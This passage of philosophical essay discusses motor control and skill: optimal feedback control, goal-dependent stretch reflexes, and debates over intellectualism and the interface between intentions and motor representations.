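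e + u₁ + u₂ + ru₁ = 0

e + u₁ + u₂ + ru₂ = 0

The two corrections must therefore be equal, and each is −e/(2 + r). With e = 1 and r = 0.5, each finger presses with 0.4 less force, so the forces become 5.6 and 4.6. An error of 0.2 remains because the extra effort of removing it would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Reducing each force by 0.5 would make the total exact but give a total penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for reducing each by 0.4.

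A controller that drives each finger to 5 behaves quite differently.

| Starting forces | Controller for the total | Cost | Controller that drives each finger to 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | no change | 0 | −2 and +2 | 4 |
| 6 and 5 | −0.4 and −0.4 | 0.2 | −1 and 0 | 0.5 |

At 7 and 3 the second controller uses effort to change something that was not wrong, and it may also do harm. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, point out that noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command. The total was exactly right before the corrections, but if each one typically missed by a tenth of its size, two corrections of 2 would leave the total off by about 0.3.

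Now suppose that the fingers must press equally hard and the total does not matter. By the same reasoning, the controller leaves 6 and 6 alone but changes 7 and 3 to 5.4 and 4.6. Todorov and Jordan simulated a similar contrast with two moving points. When the points had to stop at the same place, but it could be any place, they always ended close together, though where they stopped varied a good deal. When only the midpoint between them mattered, the midpoint varied less and the distance between the points varied more.

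Stanley's motor acuity did not explain this dependence on the goal. The tennis player has to bring her racket to the right height, and she can do it with her wrist, elbow or knees. If her elbow is already low, her wrist needs to drop less. On this theory, how far her wrist drops depends on where the rest of her body is and on the shot she is trying to play.

Dreyfus borrowed Freeman's picture of valleys but did not explain how a person's aim could shape them. The theory helps to explain this. If height stands for the error in the total, all the pairs of forces that add up to 10 lie along the floor of a valley. The controller moves the forces down towards the floor but never along it. A different task gives the valley a different shape.

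People do not follow the minimal intervention principle strictly. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (2013) examined the forces of three fingertips holding an object still. People corrected some variations that made no difference to the grasp and left some that did. Other aims, such as comfort, might explain this, but with enough extra aims any correction would count as relevant. The researcher also has to choose what the model minimises. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes models that minimise jerkiness, changes in torque or the effects of noise. A good fit shows that people move as if they were minimising some quantity, but not that their brains contain a description of it.

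### A sudden push on the arm

Researchers study fast corrections by unexpectedly pushing or pulling a person's arm and recording the muscle activity. The short-latency response begins 20 to 25 milliseconds after a muscle stretches and, in its simplest form, involves only the spinal cord. The long-latency response occurs about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the stretch. Researchers treat later activity as voluntary.

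The long-latency response depends partly on the brain. According to *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026), the motor cortex responds to a disturbance within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its response depends on the disturbance's size and direction. But cats and monkeys whose spinal cords are disconnected from their brains still show some muscle activity in this window, so the cortex cannot be the only source.

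In the 1950s the physiologist Peter Hammond told people in advance either to resist a pull on the arm or to let go. When they meant to let go, the long-latency response in the biceps was much weaker, while the short-latency response hardly changed. *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* (2014) cites nine later studies in which people's intentions affected the long-latency response.

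However, the instruction may not have changed the correction itself. Someone who means to resist could have prepared a movement that the pull triggers early. *Stabilizing stretch reflexes are modulated independently* (2019) separates the release of such a prepared movement from the reflexes that steady the arm. Instructions also do not always affect the fast response. In *Using Feedback Control to Reduce Limb Impedance during Forceful Contractions* (2017), people either kept the turning force at the elbow constant while a machine disturbed it, or did not intervene. The muscle responses in the two tasks did not clearly differ until 120 milliseconds. A difference at about 70 milliseconds was too small to be reliable.

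Krakauer describes a 1981 experiment by David Marsden and colleagues that does not depend on such instructions. People crouched with their left hand on a handle that could suddenly pull them off balance and their right hand holding either a table or a teacup. When the handle pulled, the muscle that straightens the right elbow became active if they were holding the table, which helped to steady them. With the cup, the response reversed, which would have kept the tea from spilling. Marsden's group thought that this choice of response was subconscious and might not agree with the person's own idea of what was appropriate.

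In another experiment, by Joseph Nashed and colleagues in 2012, people reached for either a small circle or a long bar, and a machine knocked the arm off course. As the minimal intervention principle predicts, a fast response brought the hand back when the target was the circle, but the hand went on in the new direction when the target was the bar, since it would still land on it.

Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026), in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, traced how a goal affects the successive responses of the stretch reflex. They reanalysed two experiments, each with 16 people, who held a robotic handle at a starting point with or without a light load pulling on it. A target then lit up, and after 250 or 750 milliseconds the robot moved the hand 3.5 centimetres towards or away from the target.

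The direction of the push and the load mattered most for the short-latency response. Between 50 and 75 milliseconds the direction of the target also affected the muscles, but its distance did not. Between 75 and 100 milliseconds the load had less effect and the target had much more. Some shoulder muscles now responded more strongly when the target was further away. Pushes away from the target produced stronger responses than pushes towards it. The statistical models used averages across participants, so they provide little information about how much individuals differ.

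Even the short-latency response depended slightly on the target in one of the two experiments, but not in the other, where the push could carry the hand all the way into a near target. Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, measured how much preparation time this tuning requires. Long-latency responses were tuned to the target after 250 milliseconds of preparation, whereas short-latency responses took 300 in one shoulder muscle and 350 in a chest muscle. Further preparation strengthened the tuning of the long-latency responses but not consistently that of the short-latency ones.

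A response that begins 25 milliseconds after the push leaves no time to take account of the target, so something must have prepared it beforehand. *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* (2021) suggests that muscle spindles, the sensors that detect stretch, become more or less sensitive depending on the movement the person is about to make. The same stretch can then produce a different signal to the spinal cord.

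Learning also affects the long-latency response. If a robot pushes people's hands sideways as they reach, as one did to the amnesic patient L.S.J., they learn to expect the push, and the direction of the force they expect alters the response. Krakauer cites experiments by Ahmadi-Pajouh and colleagues and by Franklin and Wolpert as evidence that people can learn fast corrections for a particular task over many attempts.

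### Fridland on intelligent execution

In *Skill and motor control*, Fridland uses optimal feedback control to argue against accounts that combine an intelligent plan with unintelligent execution. One of her targets is Papineau, who compares expert batting to a reflex. In Papineau's example, a batsman decides to bat aggressively, and this decision selects a set of ready responses, which then run without further thought. Fridland argues that if execution were like a reflex, it would run to the end once it had started and take much the same form every time. Something else would have fixed its path, and neither the content of the person's goals nor her intentions would affect it while it ran.

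Fridland cites Gordon Logan's finding that expert typists can stop mid-word when they hear a signal. In a later experiment by Cohen and Poldrack, beginners practised responding to a series of signals until a second task no longer disturbed them, and they could still hold back a response as quickly as before. So automatic movements can be stopped, but this is control only in Frankfurt's sense.

Her best evidence is an experiment by Jörn Diedrichsen in which people reached with both hands. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, both hands moved a single cursor, which stayed midway between them. When one hand was disturbed, only that hand corrected its movement if there were two cursors, but both hands did if there was one. The experiment closely resembles the example of the two fingers, and its result is hard to explain if each hand simply follows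 a path set in advance.

Diedrichsen's experiment is less of a problem for Papineau's idea that an intention selects the responses beforehand. The participants knew before each reach whether they were moving one cursor or two, and this could have selected a control law that then ran without further guidance. Fridland says that execution remains sensitive to the person's goals throughout. This could mean that the corrections keep serving the goal, which a rule chosen in advance would also achieve, or that they would change if the goal changed halfway through the reach. The experiment supports only the first, weaker claim. Fridland also cites a study by Liu and Todorov in which the target moved during the reach, but the participants were still aiming to reach it.

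Fridland infers that if Stanley and Krakauer were right, practice would reduce all variation in a movement equally. In fact, practice reduces the variation that matters for the task more than the rest. Stanley and Krakauer can accept this, because they never say that the reduction must be equal. But they would still have to explain how acuity becomes selective in this way.

Fridland also argues from the way people practise. In *Longer, Smaller, Faster Stronger*, she starts from the point that people cannot acquire a skill by deliberating and memorising alone. When people practise a long sequence, she argues, an associative process joins neighbouring movements and a controlled process divides the sequence into parts. A pianist might decide where each phrase ends, for example, and her playing would keep that structure after it became automatic. This is plausible for sequences, but deciding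 where the phrases end does not determine how her finger responds when a key sticks, and Fridland's original question was about adjustments like that.

### Krakauer on intelligent reflexes

Krakauer calls the long-latency responses intelligent reflexes, and by "intelligent" he means flexible and goal-directed. In *The intelligent reflex*, he argues that people acquire many such responses by first thinking about what to do. With practice, they store the result and can retrieve it quickly without working it out again. He writes that past intelligence is "baked into" reflexes and habits.

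On this view, a person stores a control policy, which is a rule that maps states of the body to commands and depends on the goal. This helps with a difficulty in Dreyfus's account, on which a driver needed a separate response for every class of curve. In the two-finger example, a person could learn through practice that each finger should remove 0.4 of the error, instead of storing an answer for each pair of forces. The rule would also work for pairs the person had never produced.

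However, Krakauer's two best examples do not show past thought guiding the response. The people holding the teacup had not practised being pulled off balance, and those reaching for the bar responded suitably without having to learn how. Krakauer recognises that some intelligent responses are available immediately, and compares them to a kitten hunting the first time it sees a bird. The intelligence of these responses therefore cannot consist in earlier deliberation, and what the person knows about the target must affect the response in some other way.

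He also quotes juggling instructions that tell the learner to throw the second ball when the first reaches its highest point. He says that practice turns this knowledge of what to do into knowledge of how to do it. The instructions explain the order and timing of the throws, but not how hard to throw or how to rescue a ball that goes too far forward, which the learner must get from somewhere else.

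Krakauer concludes that there is no real divide between Ryle and Dreyfus on one side and Stanley and Pavese on the other. He says it all depends on whether part of an action is deliberate now, was deliberate once or was always automatic. Stanley and Dreyfus could both accept this as an account of how the response developed, but it does not settle whether a stored policy is knowledge of a fact, or whether it represents anything.

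### The thermostat and the regress

A thermostat also corrects errors to meet a goal that the householder sets, but few people would call it intelligent. The comparison also applies to corrections more sophisticated than the simplest reflexes. Suppose a heating system has two radiators and must keep the average temperature of a room at 20 degrees. It could correct only the average and ignore any difference between the two ends of the room, using the same formula that applies to the two fingers. So selective correction is not enough for intelligence. Such a system could even meet Krakauer's definition, since its responses are flexible and directed at a goal.

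Fridland could reply that the motor system serves far more goals than a thermostat. People can intend to save their tea, steady themselves or hit any part of a bar, and their corrections differ accordingly. But a building with a more elaborate control panel could also be set to more goals, so this is a difference of degree.

It matters more whose goal the correction serves. A thermostat serves the householder's goal, whereas a tennis player's motor system is part of her and serves her own goal. Her pupils are also part of her but do not respond to her aims, so being part of a person is not sufficient. The player's correction meets both conditions because it is part of what she does and depends on what she wants.

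Even this combination may be too generous. A runner's heart beats faster because she has decided to run, and this serves her goal, but nobody calls it an intelligent response. Her heart rate rises in much the same way whether she is racing or catching a bus, while Marsden's elbow response depended more closely on what the person was doing, since it reversed when a cup took the place of the table. The case for intelligence is stronger still if the response suits disturbances the person has not met before and improves with deliberate practice. These are matters of degree, so there may be no exact point at which a correction starts to count as intelligent.

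Also requiring something intelligent to control the correction risks a regress like Ryle's, because that controller would need an intelligent controller of its own. The regress is avoided if a process can count as intelligent because of how it responds to goals and circumstances, without an intelligent supervisor. In the two-finger example, the controller only has to detect the error and reduce both forces, and nothing has to understand why the total should be 10.

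This saves Fridland from the regress, but it limits what "all the way down" can mean, because a single motor neuron does not respond to goals in the required way and so is not intelligent. It also weakens her original objection, because optimal feedback control describes a mechanism and still explains much of how control fits the performer's goals. Stanley and Krakauer can still deny that the process that lowers the player's wrist is intelligent, provided they accept that it depends on her goals.

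### Where the intelligence could come from

A fast correction might be intelligent in itself, because the process that makes it takes account of the person's goal at that moment. It might instead follow a fixed rule that practice has tuned intelligently, or an intention might have set it in advance. More than one of these could be true of the same movement. A player's practice might have developed the rule for adjusting her wrist, and her decision to play a drop shot might then select that rule.

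The evidence is strongest for the view that corrections are set in advance. In the experiments of Rohlén and colleagues, the responses suited the target only if the person had enough time to prepare. This helps Stanley, because someone who knows that a target is wide can form an intention that changes the correction, and the knowledge need not guide the correction once it has started. It suits Dreyfus less well, since the aim has to make a difference before there is any disturbance to respond to. He could reply that the target already draws the person's hand, and that this prepares the muscles without any goal in the mind.

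To find out whether corrections are also intelligent in themselves, researchers could change the goal during the movement. A person might reach for a small circle that turned into a bar just before the robot pushed. If the long-latency response still suited the circle, a setting made before the change would explain it. If the response suited the bar after less time than people need to prepare a new response, the correction process would itself be responding to the change. The change would have to be unexpected, because people who expected it might prepare for both shapes.

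That second result would support Dreyfus's view that people can respond intelligently without deliberating. It would not show that they do so without representations, because the process would still have to register both the position of the hand and the new target. In *Embodied Skillful Performance*, Hipolito, Baltieri and colleagues (2020) object that current models of motor control treat skilled performance as driven by knowledge, understood as explicit representations of the action. Dreyfus's defenders would have to show that a model without such representations predicts the responses equally well. Stanley could treat an accurate estimate of the hand's position as knowledge, especially on his 2017 theory, which allows knowledge to arise during an action. But if a response can conflict with what the person thinks appropriate, as Marsden's group suggested, it is doubtful that the knowledge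 belongs to that person.

Stanley can say that facts about technique guided an expert's intelligent practice, and Dreyfus can say that the expert no longer uses them. But Mazzoni and Krakauer found that the motor system also adapts in ways that defeat a person's aims, so learning that changes a movement need not be intelligent. A fair test would have two groups make the same number of reaches against the same sideways force. One group would work on a particular fault in their corrections, while the other reached without trying to improve. If both groups' long-latency responses improved equally, repetition would be enough to explain the tuning. If the first group's improved more, and kept the advantage while the participants were busy with a second task, deliberate practice would have changed a correction that happens too fast for them to think it through.

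## How an intention could guide the details of a movement

A woman who reaches for a cup of coffee intends to pick it up, and may intend nothing more detailed than that. Yet her hand opens to fit the cup, moves around the milk jug and slows down before it arrives. The experiments on fast correction suggest that details like these depend on what a person is trying to do, but they do not explain how an intention can affect details that it does not contain.

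### Two representations of one outcome

In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) call this the interface problem.

1. The woman's intention represents an outcome, that she picks up the cup.
2. Her motor system also represents outcomes, such as grasping the cup, and these motor representations guide her hand.
3. Intentions and motor representations differ in format, so no single process of planning can use both.
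4. The action goes well only if the two outcomes match, for instance because grasping the cup is part of picking it up.
5. They usually do match, and not by accident, so something must coordinate them.

The second step needs evidence, because the motor system might represent only muscle contractions. A person closes her hand to grip something with ordinary pliers, but opens it to grip with reverse pliers. Researchers have found activity in the motor system that accompanies the gripping in both cases, despite the opposite hand movements.

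The format mentioned in the third step is the way a representation presents its content. A line on a map and a list of written directions can represent the same route in different formats. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that motor representations have a distinct format that reflects what the body can do. People judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand make more mistakes when the hand is in an awkward position, as if they had to turn their own hand to match. Rotated letters do not have this effect. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, can do both tasks equally well. Intentions are free of these bodily limits. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which ones, and a representation of movements could hardly leave that open.

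If the intention and the motor representation were independent, the woman would often pick up the wrong thing. With five objects on the table and two ways of grasping each, the two states would match about one time in ten. Seeing the cup cannot explain the match by causing both states, because she can see a cup and decide to leave it alone. How a person grips an object also depends on what they mean to do next. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2020), in *Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action*, describe an experiment in which people put objects away at different heights. In the paper's example of shelving books, the higher the shelf, the lower on the spine a person takes hold.

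Even a match is not enough. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. He gets what he wanted, but he does not let go intentionally. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (2025) discusses the proposal that an intention causes an action in the right way when it does so through motor representations. But this proposal explains little without an account of how an intention produces a suitable motor representation.

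Anyone who holds that control serves the agent's goals must therefore explain how an intention could guide the details of a movement. This applies to Fridland, who holds that a player's plan shapes the player's motor routines, and to Stanley and Krakauer, who write of knowledge dictating to the automatic components of skill.

### Borrowing content from the motor system

Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an intention can take its content from a motor representation. They set aside the more obvious answer, that the brain translates the intention into motor terms, because nobody knows how such a translation would work or even how to investigate it. If someone writes "Follow this route!" beside a line on a map, the words refer to the route without describing it, so the reader doesn't have to translate a description into a line on the map. Similarly, a surgeon might imagine several ways of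 gripping a delicate structure with tweezers, find a good one and think "Do that!" Her thought is about an action, but the motor representation involved in imagining the action determines which one it is.

The woman with the cup does not need to imagine anything first. According to Butterfill and Sinigaglia, she acquired her concept of grasping partly by grasping things, and the concept still gets its meaning from a motor representation. They also cite evidence that people who see a mug sometimes represent the shape and direction of its handle in motor terms. This would allow her intention to pick out the cup as well as the grasp.

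Mylopoulos and Pacherie objected in 2017 that this account presupposes a solution to the problem. The person who writes "this route" can see the map, but nobody can inspect her own motor representations and point to one. Butterfill and Sinigaglia can answer that imagining an action makes its motor representation available to thought. But if the surgeon decided to imagine gripping rather than releasing, that decision already had to call up the right motor representation, so the same problem arises for the decision.

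Another problem is that the account explains how a motor representation could determine what an intention is about, whereas skilled control requires influence in the other direction. When a tennis player switches from a groundstroke to a drop shot, the change in her intention has to alter her movement. The account doesn't explain how an intention that refers to a drop shot produces one.

### Schemas with gaps to fill

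Mylopoulos and Pacherie's own answer relies on motor schemas, which are stored outlines of kinds of movement. A schema for grasping captures the general form of a grasp but leaves open how wide the hand opens, which way it turns and how hard it squeezes. In the case of the cup, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Through practice, the woman has acquired a schema for grasping and linked it to her concept of grasping.
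2. When she decides to grasp the cup now, the concept activates the schema.
3. Her senses supply the missing values, such as the width of the cup and its distance from her hand.
4. The completed schema is a motor representation that can guide her hand.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie call this a content-preserving causal process, since an intention to grasp causes a motor representation of grasping. They call an action concept executable if it is linked in this way to a motor schema. People have many action concepts that are not executable. For example, they know what it is for a dog to wag its tail but have no schema for doing it. Someone who cannot yet do a cartwheel may still sensibly intend to celebrate her next birthday by cartwheeling around her house if she plans to learn, but she will need the executable concept by then.

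One objection is that the term "executable" only labels the connection between thought and movement and doesn't explain it. The reply is that learning builds the connection. If a person has often thought of grasping while grasping, the concept can come to activate the schema by association, without a mechanism that translates between their formats.

That works for familiar pairs, but intentions also combine concepts in new ways. The woman may intend to lift a very hot cup slowly, by the rim, with her left hand. Her intention must affect the values in the schema as well as select it, and "slowly" must change the speed of a grasp, a wave or a pouring movement to suit each one. Associations between single concepts and single schemas do not explain this ability. Skilled performers depend on it, as the pianist does when the score changes from "soft" to "very soft".

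### Intentions about the means

In 2021 Fridland asked which intentions the motor system has to deal with. As Mylopoulos and Pacherie explain, she distinguishes general intentions, which set an end, from practical intentions, which specify the means. A gymnast may have the general intention to do a cartwheel on the beam and the practical intention to do it very slowly, pausing at the top in a straddled handstand. The intentions form a hierarchy, in which the means chosen at one level becomes the end for the level below. The motor system takes its goal from the lowest intention and works out the remaining details.

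Two skiers on a lift can both intend to reach the bottom of the slope, but the expert has a more precise and effective plan for getting there. Fridland adds that people can make such plans in visual and motor imagery, which would make the difference in format smaller than Butterfill and Sinigaglia suppose.

Fridland's evidence comes from research on adaptation to a rotated cursor. People who have adapted while reaching in one direction also compensate when they reach in nearby directions, but less so as the directions get further apart. In 2016, Day and colleagues asked whether this learning was centred on the target, on the direction in which the hand actually moved, or on the place where people said they were aiming. They found that it was centred on the aim, which agrees with the drift towards the aiming point that Mazzoni and Krakauer found. Fridland concludes that the motor system works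 towards the means a person has chosen, even when this defeats the person's final goal.

The experiment supports Fridland's view of where intention and movement meet, but provides less evidence about how they do. An aiming point is a place, which vision and the motor system can both represent. An intention to be gentle, or to pause at the top of a cartwheel, has no such obvious counterpart. Fridland answers that translation is not mysterious, and credits Shepherd (2017) with the argument that any mind with representations in several formats must translate between them. People describe what they see, so some translation between formats clearly happens, but the fact that it is common does not explain how the translation from intention to movement works.

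In *The skill of translating thought into action*, Christensen argues that people build the interface between thought and action flexibly during development and skill learning, according to the information each task requires. On his model, as Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe it, several levels of planning share a working memory and can use representations in different formats together, which Butterfill and Sinigaglia thought impossible. This would explain why Christensen, on the mountain bike, understood a technique and still failed to carry it out. Similarly, a newcomer who has studied the coaching manual would have the same plan as Gabby Douglas but would not yet have learned to turn it into movement.

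Fridland would agree that the plan is not enough. She cites evidence that as experts improve, their ideas of how a movement should go become more alike, but they still differ in how well they perform it. So differences in practical intentions cannot account for all the differences in control.

### Movements as programs

Pavese developed her answer to defend Stanley's claim that knowing how to do something involves a practical way of thinking about it. In *Practical Representation*, Pavese (2020) compares the motor system to an electronic keyboard. Each key is an elementary command, which the keyboard can carry out and which contains no other commands.

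Suppose four keyboards must play the same four-note tune. The first has only ordinary keys and needs four presses. The second has an extra button that plays two of the notes in sequence, so it needs three. The third has a button for three of the notes and needs two presses, and the fourth has a single button for the entire tune. All four can represent the tune, but they do so in different ways because they have different elementary abilities. Pavese calls a representation practical if the way it represents a task depends on such abilities.

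Her motor system breaks a task into operations it can already perform, much as a computer breaks a program into basic instructions. A machine that can multiply works out 3 × 4 in one step, while a machine that can only add has to compute 4 + 4 + 4. A child learning to use a cup might need separate commands for reaching, opening the hand, closing it and lifting. Practice can join these into one command, which psychologists call chunking.

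Pavese's account makes practical ways of thinking less mysterious. It also eases the worry that only someone who can already ride a bicycle can think of riding practically. Pavese holds that representing a task practically requires the ability to perform its parts, and a learner may have that ability before she can perform the whole task. But once practice has turned the whole task into a single command, it is again hard to distinguish having the command from being able to perform the task.

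Pavese considers the objection that a rifle also responds to a command, yet we can explain why it fires without mentioning representations. She replies by citing ideomotor apraxia, a disorder of planned movement not caused by weakness or paralysis. Patients can explain how to brush their teeth, but when asked to mime it, they hold or move the hand wrongly. A patient may fail to pick up a telephone on request and then pick it up when it rings. The failed movements are not random, so the motor system has not simply failed to respond. Pavese attributes the errors to motor commands that misrepresent the task the patient intends.

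This is a natural way to describe the disorder, but a mismatch need not be a misrepresentation. A vending machine that delivers crisps when someone presses the button for chocolate also responds in an orderly way that does not fit the request. Pavese also needs the claim that the structure of the motor command helps to explain which wrong movement the patient makes.

Robertson and Hutto (2023), in *Against intellectualism about skill*, doubt that chunks can explain how experts cope with new situations, since a chunk is a fixed sequence. They cite a study of video-game players in which highly skilled players acquired very few chunks but used a greater variety of action sequences than weaker players. Pavese can reply that chunks are only part of her account. She also relies on motor schemas, which people can revise through trial and error, and holds that the motor system issues commands as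 the task unfolds. Pavese (2026), in *Practical Representation and Procedural Control*, describes a larger hierarchy, from non-conceptual practical representations through schematic ones to practical concepts. A schema can produce a movement the performer has never made before, if the situation supplies new values. But then explaining the low ball requires explaining how the motor system chooses those values, and breaking the stroke into elementary commands does not do that.

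### Levy's argument and the cost to Stanley

Levy (2017), in *Embodied savoir-faire*, argues against Stanley that knowledge-how typically requires motor representations as well as propositional knowledge. In his view, motor representations are more than dispositions to move because they have content, and they play a central part in making knowledge-how intelligent. Since they are not propositional, Levy concludes that intellectualism is "only half right".

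Pavese can accept nearly all of this and still resist the conclusion. Someone who sees a table in front of her knows a fact, even though she represents it visually. Similarly, a skilled person could grasp a fact about how to act through a motor representation, which would then be part of her propositional knowledge.

Levy could answer that a visual representation can be accurate or inaccurate about the table, whereas a motor command prescribes a movement. Pavese says that a command can be correct or incorrect, but she measures this by whether it prescribes the task the agent intended. A command could meet that standard even when the intended movement is a bad way to reach the agent's goal. So the correctness of a command differs from the truth of a belief about how to act. Levy's argument is convincing here, though he too must explain how the propositional and motor parts of knowledge-how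 work together.

Pavese's proposal helps Stanley because a practical representation, unlike motor acuity, has parts that practice can reorganise and represents the task the agent intends. It therefore begins to explain why a movement changes when the agent's aim does. It explains precision less well, because two tennis players could have the same commands in the same order but differ in how accurately their muscles carry them out.

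The improvement also comes from the motor representation rather than from knowledge of the fact. Both players may know that *this* is a way to get a low ball over the net, but one may have a better motor program for doing it. Robertson and Hutto argue that the propositional knowledge then contributes nothing, since the right motor representations would be enough. That goes too far, because a player's knowledge that her opponent is standing far back still explains why she chose a drop shot, and motor representations without a suitable link to her aims would not produce the shot when she wanted it. But their objection succeeds for the angle of her wrist, which her propositional knowledge does not help explain.

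If Stanley counts the motor program as part of knowing a fact, he uses "knowledge of facts" too broadly. His claim in *Know How* that the same general mechanisms apply knowledge in every skill was bold and distinctive. Pavese's account is incompatible with this claim, because it makes the way a person represents a task depend on her particular motor abilities. Mylopoulos and Pacherie report Daniel Burnston's further objection that the representations behind skilled movement have no definite propositional content. If he is right, they cannot be knowledge of a fact, however a person grasps that fact.

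Pavese has since adopted a more modest position. Her chapter *Intellectualisms*, in her book *The Practical Mind* (2026), defends an intellectualism that explains skill in terms of knowledge without fully identifying the two. Stanley could accept this more easily than the claim that the performer knows every detail of a movement.

Research on what skilled people see gives him some support. Sinigaglia and Butterfill discuss a study by Aglioti and colleagues in which basketball players predicted from a shooter's body movements whether a shot would go in, and did so better than people whose experience came from watching. In another study, people who learned an unusual way of walking while blindfolded became better at recognising it by sight, and the better they had learned to do the walk, the more accurately they recognised it. These results support Stanley and Williamson's suggestion that motor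 ability can be a source of knowledge. However, they concern knowledge of actions that a person watches, and do not show that such knowledge guides her own movements.

They also mean that an answer to the interface problem should explain how motor representations affect thought as well as how intentions affect movement. Sinigaglia and Butterfill favoured their own answer in 2014, but in 2020 they concluded that several answers were available and that there was not yet evidence to choose between them.

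### Dreyfus without an interface

Dreyfus would probably say that the problem arises only if we assume representations. If an absorbed expert has no represented goal and her motor system represents nothing, no contents have to match. The cup draws the thirsty woman's hand, which takes the right shape because of how she has learned to respond to cups. Robertson and Hutto defend a similar view today. They think flexible habits can account for skilled adjustments, and that adding propositional knowledge to a theory that already includes the right dispositions explains nothing more.

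The apraxic patient who answers a ringing telephone gives this reply some support, because the situation brings out a movement that a request could not. But most people can also pick up a telephone when someone asks them to, or pretend to pick one up when there is none in the room. Dreyfus would have to explain how a few words can produce the movement without a suitable situation. He could say that the request changes the situation for someone who understands it. He would then have to explain how understanding the request prepares her hand to make the movement, and why it doesn't do so in the patient, who also understands the request.

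Even if Dreyfus confines himself to absorbed action, he has to explain how an intention could guide the details of a movement, since he accepts that people plan and start their overall actions. Suppose a woman is already reaching for the handle of a hot cup when she decides to give the cup to a guest. She now takes it by the hot side so that he can have the handle. The cup has not changed, but its handle no longer draws her hand. Dreyfus would have to explain, without appealing to representations, how her decision made that difference.
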